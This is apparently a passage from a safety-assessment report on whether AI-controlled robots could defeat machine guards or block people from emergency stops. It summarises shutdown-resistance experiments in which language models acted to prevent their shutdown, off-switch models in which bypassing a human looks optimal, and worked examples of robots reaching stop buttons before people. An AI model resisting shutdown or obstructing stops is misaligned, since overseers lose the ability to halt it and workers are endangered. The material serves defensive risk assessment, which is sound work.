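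A robot tampering with another robot's stop circuit can walk round the other robot, look at it from the front and use both hands. If it trips the other robot's stop by mistake, it keeps its own power and can carry on. It may also reach a button that the other robot cannot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises two robots dividing the work on a single task. An assessor who has established that a humanoid can't reach its own back should therefore repeat the check with a second robot beside it. A moving robot is harder to tamper with, and none of the results for screws or connectors came from work on a walking machine.

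A mobile robot that passes a **fixed wall cabinet** every day can learn its exact position. That brings the robot closer to the 97% it achieved at taught screw positions than to the 57% from one scan. The lighting also stays much the same, and at night there may be nobody to interrupt a half-hour job. Of the three, the fixed cabinet is probably the easiest to reach and work on, unless a lock or a barrier keeps the robot away.

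### How quickly the ratings go out of date

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots' ability to connect cables inside a PC as having "significant limits in lab". By November, a general-purpose model was plugging cables into a real PC, but it used the power, earphone and USB sockets, which are normally on the outside of the case. The harder job of routing flexible cables inside the case remained unsolved. Also in November, Google DeepMind reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its previous model's, depending on the task. If a gain of that size applied to screwing in a light bulb, the July figure of 36% would have risen to between 47% and 72%.

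A robot can improve without any change to its body or its AI model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which robot arms controlled by Astra had to stand three bottles upright. The arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. With new control software and the same model, they succeeded in all 10 attempts, taking a median of 4 minutes.

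In tests from July 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, and could not control a humanoid without a controller trained beforehand. An assessor should therefore ask which AI model a robot uses, how the model controls the robot, and which force and touch sensors the robot has. Skills may also transfer between robots. Google DeepMind (2026) says that one of its July models can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

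### Grades for each ability

In the table, "ordinary settings" means autonomous work in places that nobody had arranged for the trial, including warehouses in normal operation. "Prepared settings" includes trials that began with the part or tool already in the gripper.

| Ability | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting to the device | Shown in ordinary settings | Commercial delivery, warehouse and inspection robots |
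| Moving an object, or placing it over something | Shown in ordinary settings | Warehouse picking above 99%; humanoid sorting brackets at 96% |
| Finding a small part | Shown only in prepared settings | 57% of 204 fasteners removed after one scan, 83% with a closer look |
| Turning fasteners | Shown only in prepared settings | 97% of 204 at positions a person had taught |
| Opening an enclosure | Shown only in prepared settings | Covers removed from 72 of 92 used units; keys only in locks that the robot had probably practised on |
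| Plugging in a connector | Shown only in prepared settings | 136 of 150 plugs, already in the gripper |
| Operating a panel switch | Shown only in prepared settings | Autonomous switchgear robot; humanoid under remote control |
| Finding, picking up and using a hand tool | Not shown | Drill lifted in 4 of 5 trials but not used |
| Rewiring a cabinet in use | Not shown | Terminal blocks fitted before wiring |
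| Disabling a safety device from start to finish | Not shown | No trial on a door switch, light curtain or emergency stop among these studies |

The first two grades justify assuming that a capable mobile robot can reach a safeguard and put something in front of it. For the prepared-only abilities, an assessor should assume that a robot could succeed if it has worked at the same machine for months or if a person controls it remotely. "Not shown" refers only to published trials, and robot makers may have unreleased results. A buyer can ask the supplier whether anyone has tested the robot on a door switch or a stop button, and what happened.

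## Deciding what the human defeat rate says about robots

A robot with the skill to disable a door switch may never do so. The German surveys are a tempting guide to how often robots would try, because capable robots work in the same places as the workers in the surveys and may soon use the same tools. The argument goes like this:

1. Workers often defeat safeguards.
2. They need only modest skill and ordinary tools.
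3. Capable robots will have that skill.
4. Therefore, safeguards will not reliably hold against robots.

### Testing each step

Step 1 is broadly true, but the IFA survey's estimate that 10% of machines have a permanently defeated safeguard reflects the behaviour of employees who had time at the machine, a reason to bypass its safeguard and, in many firms, a manager who let them. Lüken and colleagues add that in many cases the person responsible faced no negative consequences, while defeating the safeguard brought the benefit of faster work. A robot may have the same access to the machine but lack the motive or the permission.

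Step 2 has the best evidence, since most defeats in the HVBG study needed no special tool or key. However, the forms leave out failed attempts, so they do not show how often modest skill is enough to defeat a safeguard.

Step 3 was only partly true in late 2026. Robots could reach a machine and put something in front of a sensor, but they removed screws and covers only under prepared conditions. Robots are improving quickly, so an assessor should probably treat this step as true for a machine that will run for another ten years.

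The conclusion may mean that a typical door switch would fail if a capable robot tried to disable it, or that robots will often defeat safeguards. Steps 2 and 3 are enough to support the first reading, and step 1 adds only that weak devices are common. The second reading also requires the premise that robots will try about as often as workers do, and the surveys contain no evidence for this.

The 10% figure also combines three rates that an assessor of robots needs to separate. Suppose workers try to defeat a safeguard on 14% of machines, succeed 90% of the time and leave 80% of the successful defeats in place. About 10% of machines then have a defeated safeguard. The result is the same if workers try on half of all machines, succeed 40% of the time and leave half of those defeats in place. In the first case the safeguards are weak but workers rarely try to defeat them, while in the second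 they withstand most attempts. The short times and simple tools in the HVBG forms fit the first case better, which is the worse case for a site with capable robots.

### Choosing a reference group

A base rate is how often something happens in a reference group, and an assessor can use it as the starting estimate for a new case. The choice of group can completely change that estimate. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only those based on counting frequencies.

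The mobile robot beside the milling cell could count as a worker with hands, which suggests a defeat rate near 10%. It could count as equipment that carries out instructions, like a conveyor, which suggests a rate near zero. Or it could count as a visitor with no work to do at the cell, a group the surveys did not cover. All three descriptions are accurate, but they imply different reasons for tampering.

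*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that statistics alone cannot determine the right group for an individual case, but can reduce the problem when somebody makes many predictions at once. This is possible for a manufacturer with records from thousands of robots, but not for a site with two.

The most useful comparison group for a site is therefore other robots with the same AI controller, similar instructions and similar work. If a supplier has complete logs from 50 robots over a year and none tried to defeat a safeguard, the 95% upper limit on the rate of attempts is about 6% per robot per year. The real limit is higher, because 50 copies of the same software are not independent observations. After a major software update, the old records are weaker evidence.

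The right group depends on why a robot would tamper with a safeguard, so an assessor should consider each possible reason separately. A worker might order the robot to tamper, an attacker might take over its AI controller, or the controller might treat the safeguard as an obstacle to its task.

### When a worker gives the order

The human surveys are most relevant when a worker orders a robot to defeat a safeguard, because the motive is still the worker's. An operator who loses 22.5 minutes a shift to a slow door has the same reason to want it bypassed whether a person or a robot does the bypassing.

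Using a robot to defeat a safeguard saves the operator time. If giving the order takes half a minute, the operator more than recovers that time at the first 90-second jam in the milling cell. Defeating the safeguard by hand takes three hours, which the operator needs eight shifts to recover. Permanent fixing and concealed mounting therefore lose some of their effect when a robot does the work, but they still help if the robot lacks the skill or reach.

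On the other hand, the operator has to put the request into words or code, which can leave a record, and the AI controller may refuse. The surveys did not cover robots, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it would refuse. Refusal is also less likely to help if the order doesn't mention the safeguard. For example, if an operator tells the robot to keep castings moving whatever happens, the AI controller has to work out for itself that it should not treat the door switch as an obstacle to clear.

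### When an attacker takes over

An attacker who controls a robot faces the same weak switches as a worker, so the evidence on how easily those switches fail still applies. But the rate at which workers defeat safeguards for convenience is not evidence of how often somebody will attack.

That frequency may not have a stable value, because attackers can respond to what the defender does. In Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, where the defences are probably strongest, and the bottom two, which are likely to fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, so the attacker's response to the ranking makes it wrong.

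Secrecy does not remove the problem, because an attacker can also investigate before choosing a target. Brown and Cox give an example with two targets, where an attack would succeed 60% of the time on one and 30% on the other. Putting all the protection on the weaker target saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out in advance that an attack on that target would fail, and then switches to the other, dividing the protection saves 576,000.

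A site that spends its whole budget on the door switch may leave the emergency stop unprotected against an attacker who finds the switch too difficult. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the protection that limits the worst expected loss across a range of possible attack probabilities. For sabotage, this is more sensible than basing protection on a single guessed probability.

### When the safeguard is in the way of the task

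An AI controller could also tamper with a safeguard that nobody asked it to touch. If its only goal is to clear jams, a closed door or a stopped arm reduces its success. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of this conflict between a robot and a human who can switch it off.

The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, a perfectly rational human allows a good action and stops a bad one.

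Suppose the robot at the milling cell considers reaching in to free a casting. The numbers in the table match a hotel-booking example in Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The last row adds a calculation for a human whose answers are sometimes wrong.

| | Robot is unsure | Robot is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is good | 60% | 90% |
| Average value if good | +30 | +45 |
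| Average value if bad | −20 | −5 |
| Expected value of acting without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Expected value of asking | 18 | 40.5 |
| Expected value of switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate above which acting is better | 31% | 1.2% |

For the unsure robot, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. Asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, because it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, asking is never worse, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

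The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, from 8 points in the first column to half a point in the second. If waiting for an answer costs one point, the confident robot does better by acting. Mistaken answers have the same effect. Let *G* be the expected gain from good outcomes and *L* the expected loss from bad ones, here 18 and 8 for the unsure robot. As long as acting looks better than switching off, asking is worthwhile only if the share of wrong answers is below

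*L* / (*G* + *L*)

A confident robot would therefore have a reason to bypass a supervisor who was wrong only 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that ignoring a human is sometimes right, for instance when a toddler riding in a self-driving car presses its off switch.

A door interlock fits this model badly because it stops the machine when the door opens, whether the robot's action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision if that decision is unrelated to the value of the action. An AI controller might therefore defer to a supervisor but still treat a tripped light curtain as a breakdown to work around, unless its training or instructions connect the safeguard with what people want.

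The robot may also know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion program suits. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
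|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth zero. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the program only on the new system, which earns an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the two have the same goal and the person makes no mistakes.

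A robot whose camera can see inside the milling cell may have a similar advantage over the operator at the panel. Giving the operator more information may not solve the problem, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant deferred less because the human was better informed.

These models identify conditions under which an agent would gain from bypassing a human, but they do not predict what a given AI controller will do. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Avoiding a stop may help it finish a task, but this does not show that it will avoid the stop after weighing all its goals. Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophes, but the same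 objection applies to a robot at a door switch.

### Tests with an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the off-switch problem into a small computer test that is now mainly of historical interest. A simulated robot crosses a warehouse drawn as a grid, earning 50 points for reaching the goal and losing one for each step. The direct route includes a square that has a 50% chance of halting the robot for the rest of the run. A button off that route disables this interruption.

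The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the robot, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). Under the original rules, an interrupted run lasts 100 steps and scores −100. The direct route therefore averages

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 points,

compared with a certain 38 for the detour. A system that learns only from its score has a strong reason to disable the interruption, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. Leike and colleagues also kept a hidden safety score that counts only uninterrupted runs, so that the direct route comes out ahead by 42 to 38.

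A good safety score can be misleading too. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the test with four language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score, but it walked into the interruption square, and its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. If a robot leaves a stop button alone in a trial, an assessor should check that it recognised the button.

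More recent experiments have given language models real tasks to finish. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The trials do not show how often robots would do this in ordinary work, or whether one would physically disable a machine guard.

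Experiments without a robot have found that instructions make a large difference to whether a model allows a shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with a shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when nobody had told it in advance to allow one. The measure was strict, since any other next step counted as a failure. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, and to 100% when they also made clear that this took priority over its task. Google DeepMind concludes that the resistance in this test came mainly from ambiguous instructions and points to a risk of accidents more than to a drive to survive.

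Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is encouraging for a site that can control its robots' instructions, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that receives ten stop commands a day for 300 days a year could ignore nine of them a year. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work in other settings.

Where an instruction appears also affects how often models obey it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put safety rules in the system prompt. In some conditions, models interfered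 with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

Thorstad objects that the resistance remaining after clear instructions came largely from one model, Grok 4, and that none of the tasks involved significant harm. The differences between models are a good reason to test the model used on site, and they rule out using any of these percentages as a base rate for robots in general.

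### Multiplying three chances

An assessor can still make a rough estimate of the chance per year that a robot leaves people without protection. The assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the robot gets a motive or an order to defeat a safeguard within the year, that it succeeds if it tries, and that nobody notices and corrects the defeat in time.

Security engineers estimate risk in a similar way. *Logical Foundations for Protecting Materials and Facilities from those with Malicious Intent* (Caskey, Williams and colleagues, 2021) cites a formula from Garcia's 2008 book on physical protection systems, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that the security system fails to stop it and by the consequences. The estimate for robots replaces the chance that the security system fails with the chance that the robot's attempt succeeds and goes unnoticed. The consequences need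 a separate assessment, because a defeated switch on a small conveyor is less serious than one on a robot arm.

All the percentages in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result moves.

| Factor | Low values | High values | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive or order within a year | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Success if the robot tries | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Nobody notices and corrects it in time | 10% | 50% | 5 |
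| Product | 0.06% | 12% | 200 |

The low values give one such defeat in about 1,700 robot-years, and the high values give one in about eight. Motive accounts for the largest part of the difference. With the other two factors at their high values, a better switch that reduces success to 30% would lower the product from 12% to 4.5%. In the same way, closer monitoring that reduces the third factor to 10% would lower the product to 2.4%, and reducing the chance of a motive or order to 2% would lower it to 0.8%.

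The human evidence is mainly useful for estimating a robot's chance of success, because it shows how little effort it takes to defeat many switches. An assessor then has to adjust that estimate for the skill and reach of the robot on site. The evidence helps estimate the chance of a motive only when a worker orders the robot to defeat the safeguard.

About half of the respondents in the IFA survey reported that a superior had known about a defeat, which also bears on the third factor, because it shows that a manager's knowledge does not guarantee a repair. For this estimate, a defeat that somebody sees and ignores should count as unnoticed. The 10% survey figure does not belong in any row of the table, since it already combines attempts, successes and how long defeats last.

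Multiplying averages can also be badly wrong when the factors depend on each other. Suppose a robot under an attacker's control would succeed 30% of the time by day and 90% at night, and would go unnoticed 10% of the time by day and 80% at night. The averages are 60% and 45%, which multiply to 27%. But an attacker who waits for night has a 72% chance of succeeding unnoticed. Brown and Cox likewise point out that an attack's chance of success depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait for good conditions.

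It is therefore best to calculate the product separately for orders, attackers and the AI controller's own choices, and to use the conditions an attacker would choose. Caskey and colleagues caution that any calculated risk reflects one moment and one set of perspectives. A new AI controller or a change in the robot's instructions is reason enough to repeat the estimate.

### Logs, personal gain and identical copies

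Robots do not go home earlier when they finish a job, and they do not get tired of waiting for a door. They therefore lack much of what drives people to defeat safeguards, unless their training or instructions put the time pressure back. An AI controller whose training rewards only castings per hour has an incentive much like that of an operator on piecework, but no fear of injury or dismissal to restrain it.

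A robot can record its movements, camera footage and the commands it receives in far more detail than a site could reasonably demand of a worker. Even if people could use these logs to detect 90% of defeats within an hour, the logs would lower the third factor only if somebody checked them and acted, and if neither the AI controller nor an attacker could alter them. They would also not protect a person who entered the cell during that hour.

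The most important disadvantage is that many robots may run copies of the same AI controller. Workers differ in experience, caution and mood, but copies given the same instructions may all react to a slow door in the same way. Suppose each of twenty robots has a 1% chance per year of defeating a safeguard. If they act independently, the chance of at least one defeat in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and several at once would be very unlikely. If they all act alike, the chance of any defeat is 1%, but all twenty robots would then defeat their safeguards.

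Both cases have the same expected number of defeats, 0.2 a year, but the second is much harder to manage. A site can usually cope with one robot out of order by stopping it and using the others, but it may not have enough people to deal with twenty at once. A single faulty update or successful attack could also affect many sites on the same day.

Using identical robots makes the problem easier to fix, because a manufacturer that discovers one robot defeating a safeguard can correct them all. This works best if the behaviour first appears at a single site, for instance because the manufacturer releases updates gradually. However, identical robots are poor at monitoring one another. If one robot checks another for tampering and both have the same AI controller, a mistake that leads the monitored robot to bypass a door switch may also lead the monitoring robot to judge the bypass acceptable.

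## Checking whether people can reach the stop when a robot is in the way

If a site cannot rely on one robot to catch another's mistakes, a person has to stop the machine and needs a clear route to a working button or switch. The mobile robot travels past the milling cell's two emergency stops and its disconnector. It might block one of them because it has stalled, is holding somebody against the fence, or has an AI controller that is trying to keep people away.

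### Where stops and disconnectors have to be

ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires a stop at every operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows it is unnecessary, and anywhere else the assessment identifies. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's summary of the 2015 edition, quotes entrances, exits and loading zones as examples of such other places. Buttons must be "directly accessible" to the operator and to anyone else who might need them, and should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. According to Leuze, large installations also need either pull cords or stops along the guards, with a maximum distance between stops.

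IEC 60204-1 has similar rules for the disconnector. IDEC's *Group Safety Standards IEC60204-1* explains that the handle must be outside the enclosure and easy to reach, at a height of 0.6 to 1.9 metres. If people are meant to use it in an emergency, it must be red on a yellow background, like a stop button.

NFPA 79, the American standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machinery, lets designers put the disconnector in a separate enclosure up to 20 feet (6.1 metres) from the main one. UL Solutions' *Machine supply circuit and disconnecting means* adds that the disconnector must be readily accessible and in sight of the main enclosure. NFPA's (2022) draft revisions to the standard define "in sight" as visible and no more than 15 metres away. A humanoid 1.81 metres tall could hide the handle by standing in front of it, even if the installation met the rule when it was inspected.

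Under OSHA's electrical rules, quoted in an OSHA letter from October 2005, equipment is "readily accessible" only if people can reach it quickly, without climbing over or removing obstacles or fetching a ladder. A lock is acceptable if everyone who may need access has the key. A disconnector behind a parked robot is not readily accessible, because somebody has to move the robot first. In an April 2010 citation, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA also cited an employer for emergency stops that it said were not readily accessible.

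### What has to stay clear

The most exact clearance rules are for electrical equipment. eCFR's *Subpart S—Electrical*, the current text of the American regulations, requires employers to keep a working space in front of equipment that people may have to service while it is live. For equipment up to 600 volts, the space must be at least 762 millimetres wide, or as wide as the equipment if that is more, and at least 0.9 to 1.2 metres deep, depending on the voltage and on what is opposite. Nobody may use the space for storage.

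An assessor can use these dimensions to mark a rectangle on the floor plan in front of the cabinet. They may not protect access to a stop button on a fence, because the button may have no live parts that anyone would service. A robot can also block the cabinet without entering the rectangle. The regulations generally require only one entrance to the working space, so a robot that stalls there can cut off the whole area.

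None of these provisions mentions an obstacle that moves by itself. The closest is an interpretation in which OSHA (1999) told a manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the space must be clear at all times. OSHA ruled out even "intermittent/incidental storage of nonpermanent equipment or furniture" that could hinder access in an emergency. A robot that waits in front of the cabinet for its next job fits this description fairly well. It is less clear whether the description covers a robot that drives through the space every few minutes, since nobody is storing it there.

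ISO 13850 suggests placing stop buttons away from busy areas to prevent accidental presses rather than obstruction. If a site later sends mobile robots past a button in a previously quiet area, both become more likely. The original risk assessment will not have considered either, so a new robot route is a reason to repeat the assessment.

### Robots that stall, pin people or keep them away

A stalled robot is only an obstacle, so the assessor needs to know who can move it and how long that takes. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department reported dozens of incidents in which driverless cars interfered with its crews, some by stopping in the way. A factory robot is smaller than a car and easier to walk around, but an aisle is narrower than a street.

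A person pinned by a robot can reach only what is within arm's length, so even the nearest stop button may be useless to them if it is two metres away. This danger has been known since at least 1984, when the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated the death of a die-casting worker whom a robot had pinned against a steel pole. The assessor should measure the distance to the stop from wherever a colleague is likely to be, and ask whether anybody would notice if the worker were alone.

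Stopping the robot may not free the person. After a category 0 stop, the brakes hold the arm in place, possibly with somebody trapped behind it. IDEC notes that an emergency stop must not impair functions for releasing trapped people. An assessor should ask the manufacturer how to move the arm without power, and whether one person can do it.

There appears to be no documented incident in which a robot moved to keep people away from a stop. Palisade Research's shutdown trials did not test whether a robot would physically block a person. The lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring, because few robots capable of obstructing people have worked next to them for long, and witnesses could easily mistake obstruction for a malfunction.

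### Three employees and a dancing humanoid

People can struggle to stop a robot even when it is not resisting them. In early 2026, a humanoid at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table while dancing, and staff had to restrain it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) cites a report that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode.

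Accounts differ on how the staff tried to switch off the robot. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes one employee holding the robot while using a phone, apparently to find the controls in an app, and two colleagues joining in. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* describes three employees fumbling with a remote control. It adds that the episode was brief and the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

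Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. According to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026), the company said the robot was closer to a table than usual, at a guest's request, and that the lack of space had affected its movements. If so, the robot was carrying out someone's command but in the wrong place.

Whether the staff used a phone or a remote, they had to find the right control while holding on to a machine with swinging arms. Jacobs quotes a Reddit user who asked why the robot had no large red button on its back. The question doesn't prove that it had none, and somebody would still have had to reach past the arms to press one there. An assessor can test this on site by leaving the stop device in its usual pocket or drawer and timing how long an employee who rarely uses it takes to stop a robot in a cleared area. Stopping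 the robot is likely to take several times as long if the employee has to unlock a phone and open an app as it would with a button.

### Whether a person could push past

Manufacturers often publish a robot's mass and speed, but these figures do not show how hard the robot can push or how well it resists a push. Simple physics gives a first estimate for a robot that stands still and does not react. To slide it, a person has to overcome the friction under its feet, which is

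*F* = *μmg*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *m* the robot's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. To tip it over, the person needs a force of

*F* = *mgd*/*h*

where *h* is the height of the push and *d* is the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of its feet. The table assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, a distance *d* of 15 centimetres and a push at 1.3 metres.

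| Robot | Mass | Force to slide it | Force to tip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics' Digit 5 | 129 kg | 760 newtons | 146 newtons |
| Neura Robotics' humanoid | 80 kg | 470 newtons | 91 newtons |

A person who can push with 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms, can't slide either robot aside but has more than enough force to tip either one over. In practice, a humanoid with working balance control would step back or lean into the push, so it might or might not move out of the way. A heavy wheeled base with its brakes locked would be harder to tip.

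Tipping a robot over may not clear the route either. A fallen Digit 5 would be a 1.81-metre obstacle across the aisle, too heavy for most people to drag. Anyone who has to climb over it does not have ready access in OSHA's sense.

A moving robot is harder to get past. If a 75-kilogram person walking at 1.6 metres a second meets Digit 5 coming the other way at 1.5 metres a second, and the two stay in contact, the person is pushed backwards at about 0.36 metres a second. If the robot weighed 80 kilograms and moved at the same speed, both would stop. The calculation covers only the first moment of contact, before either pushes with its legs.

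Limits on contact force protect people from injury, but they don't guarantee a clear route to the stop. If the safety controller stops the robot when someone pushes it, the robot stays where it is, perhaps with its brakes on.

Whether a person can squeeze past a robot to reach the stop depends on the width of the aisle. A robot 60 centimetres wide in the middle of a 1.5-metre aisle leaves 45 centimetres on each side. For comparison, the trade publication IPESearch gives 70 centimetres as the minimum clear width inside electrical enclosures that people enter. A robot that holds its arms out could block the gaps.

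### Who reaches the button first

A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a common figure in machine safety, needs 5 seconds to reach a stop button 8 metres away. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in that time. If it sets off at the same moment and nothing is in its way, it can reach the button first from anywhere less than 7.5 metres away.

In general, if the person is at distance *d* and walks at speed *v*, and the robot moves at speed *u* after a delay of *t* seconds, the robot arrives first if its own distance from the button is less than

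*u*(*d*/*v* − *t*)

With a delay of one second, this distance falls from 7.5 to 6 metres.

Suppose the person stands 8 metres west of the button beside the cell door. The robot is 4 metres east and 3 metres north of the person, so it is 5 metres from both the person and the button. The site is considering adding a second button 6 metres north of the person and a third 10 metres west of the person. It could also give the person a remote stop that takes one second to press.

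| Stop | Person needs | Robot needs | First, if both start together | First, if the robot starts a second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door button, 8 m east | 5.0 s | 3.3 s | Robot | Robot |
| Second button, 6 m north | 3.8 s | 3.3 s | Robot | Person |
| Third button, 10 m west | 6.3 s | 9.5 s | Person | Person |
| Remote stop in a pocket | 1.0 s | 3.3 s to reach the person | Person | Person |

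The second button is the closest to the person, but the robot is as near to it as to the door button, so it helps only if the robot delays. The third button is the furthest away, but it is the only fixed button the person can count on reaching before the robot. Distance to the nearest stop is therefore a poor measure of access when a robot might interfere, and two buttons in opposite directions are better than two on the same side.

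The person may not realise this in time. Someone who walks towards the door for two seconds before turning round has 13.2 metres to go to the western button and arrives after just over ten seconds. A colleague inside the fence would be exposed to the moving arm throughout.

Changes in speed can reverse these results. A person who runs at 3 metres a second reaches the door button in 2.7 seconds, ahead of the robot. If the person walks and the robot moves at 3 metres a second, the robot reaches the western button in 4.8 seconds and would get to any of the three buttons before the person. An assessor should use the top speed of the robot on site and the walking speed of the site's slowest employee.

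Comparing arrival times at the button also does not account for obstruction along the way. Suppose a person in a narrow aisle is 20 metres from a button and the robot is one metre ahead of them. The person would need 12.5 seconds to reach the button and the robot 12.7, so by the formula the person would arrive first, even though the robot is blocking the aisle. An assessor should check the narrow points on each route as well as the button.

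### What a remote stop changes

A remote stop is the fastest option in the table, but it halts only the machine it belongs to. Stopping the mobile robot this way takes one second plus the robot's stopping time. If the danger is the arm in the milling cell, the mobile robot's remote only helps to clear the way.

Whether the remote helps then depends on when the person presses it. If the person presses it after one second, the robot has covered 1.5 of the 5 metres to the door button and halts up to 3.5 metres short of it, leaving the person room to walk past. If the person waits until the robot is standing at the button, the remote stops the robot there, where it blocks the way to the button. A remote that stops the cell itself avoids this problem, as long as its signal does not depend on the robot.

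According to IDEC, ISO 13850 does not allow a machine to rely only on wireless stops. At least one emergency stop must always be available on the machine, for instance in a fixed position, in case the remote is missing or inactive. On a mobile robot, that button is on its body. This makes sense for a stalled robot, since anyone can walk up and press the button, but it may be the hardest stop to reach if the robot is swinging its arms or moving to keep people away.

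A machine may not stay stopped after someone presses the emergency stop button. The standard requires an intentional human action to reset the stop, but the button works the same way whether a human or a robot turns it, so a robot that can turn a knob might be able to release it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so the robot would also have to operate the start control. After pressing a stop, a person should stay beside it or make sure that the robot has stopped too.

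### Several robots at once

A second robot can cancel the advantage of the western button. If it starts 6 metres from that button, it gets there in 4 seconds, while the person needs 6.3. Two robots could then block all three fixed buttons, although neither is faster than the person. The robots would have to coordinate or react in the same way, which is plausible if both run the same AI controller.

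Robots in a fleet can also block people by chance. Suppose each of ten robots spends 2% of its time in the working space in front of the cabinet, and only one fits there at a time. The space is then occupied 20% of the time. If a network fault halts the whole fleet at a random moment, there is a one in five chance that a robot is blocking the disconnector. The chance is higher if the fleet software uses that spot as a waiting area, so an assessor should ask for a map of where the robots actually pause.

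A button that stops every robot has the same drawback. ISO 13850 normally requires an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but it allows separate zones, for instance if stopping everything would create new hazards. Robots that stop in the aisles could block an exit as well as a disconnector. If the site divides the robots into zones, people at each button must be able to see which robots it stops. This is difficult because a robot may have left the zone by the time someone presses the button.

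Remote stops have a similar problem. If twenty robots had twenty identical remotes, a frightened employee would have to guess which one to press. According to IDEC's summary of IEC 60204-1, wireless controls must make clear which machine they operate. A single remote for the whole fleet avoids the guesswork but can leave robots stopped in the aisles.

### Reaching a switch on the robot's body

A wall switch can't stop a robot that runs on its battery, so it matters more that people can reach a switch on the robot itself. According to IDEC, IEC 60204-1 requires a disconnector for each incoming power supply and for each one mounted on the machine. To use a switch on the robot, a person has to come within arm's length of it, which probably also puts them within reach of the robot's arms.

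The height rule suits a machine that stays upright. A switch 1.2 metres up the back of a standing humanoid meets the rule, but the switch may drop below 0.6 metres when the robot sits down. If the robot falls on its back, the switch is underneath it, and someone would have to roll the robot over to reach it. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. An assessor can check this with the robot switched off and properly supported, by trying to reach the switch with the robot standing, seated and lying down.

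## Choosing and testing protection against physical defeat

An assessment may find many weaknesses, such as a disconnector that ends up underneath a fallen robot, and few sites can correct them all at once. For ordinary defeat, KANBrief recommends first giving workers as little reason as possible to defeat a safeguard, then making defeat harder, then detecting it. The first step helps the other two because obstacles and alarms work better when few people want to get past them. Robots and saboteurs may have reasons that the site cannot remove, so protection against them cannot start with that step.

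### Removing the reason

Since 2023, ISO 13849-1 has required designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). This usually means providing a mode in which people can safely do the job that tempts them to bypass a guard door.

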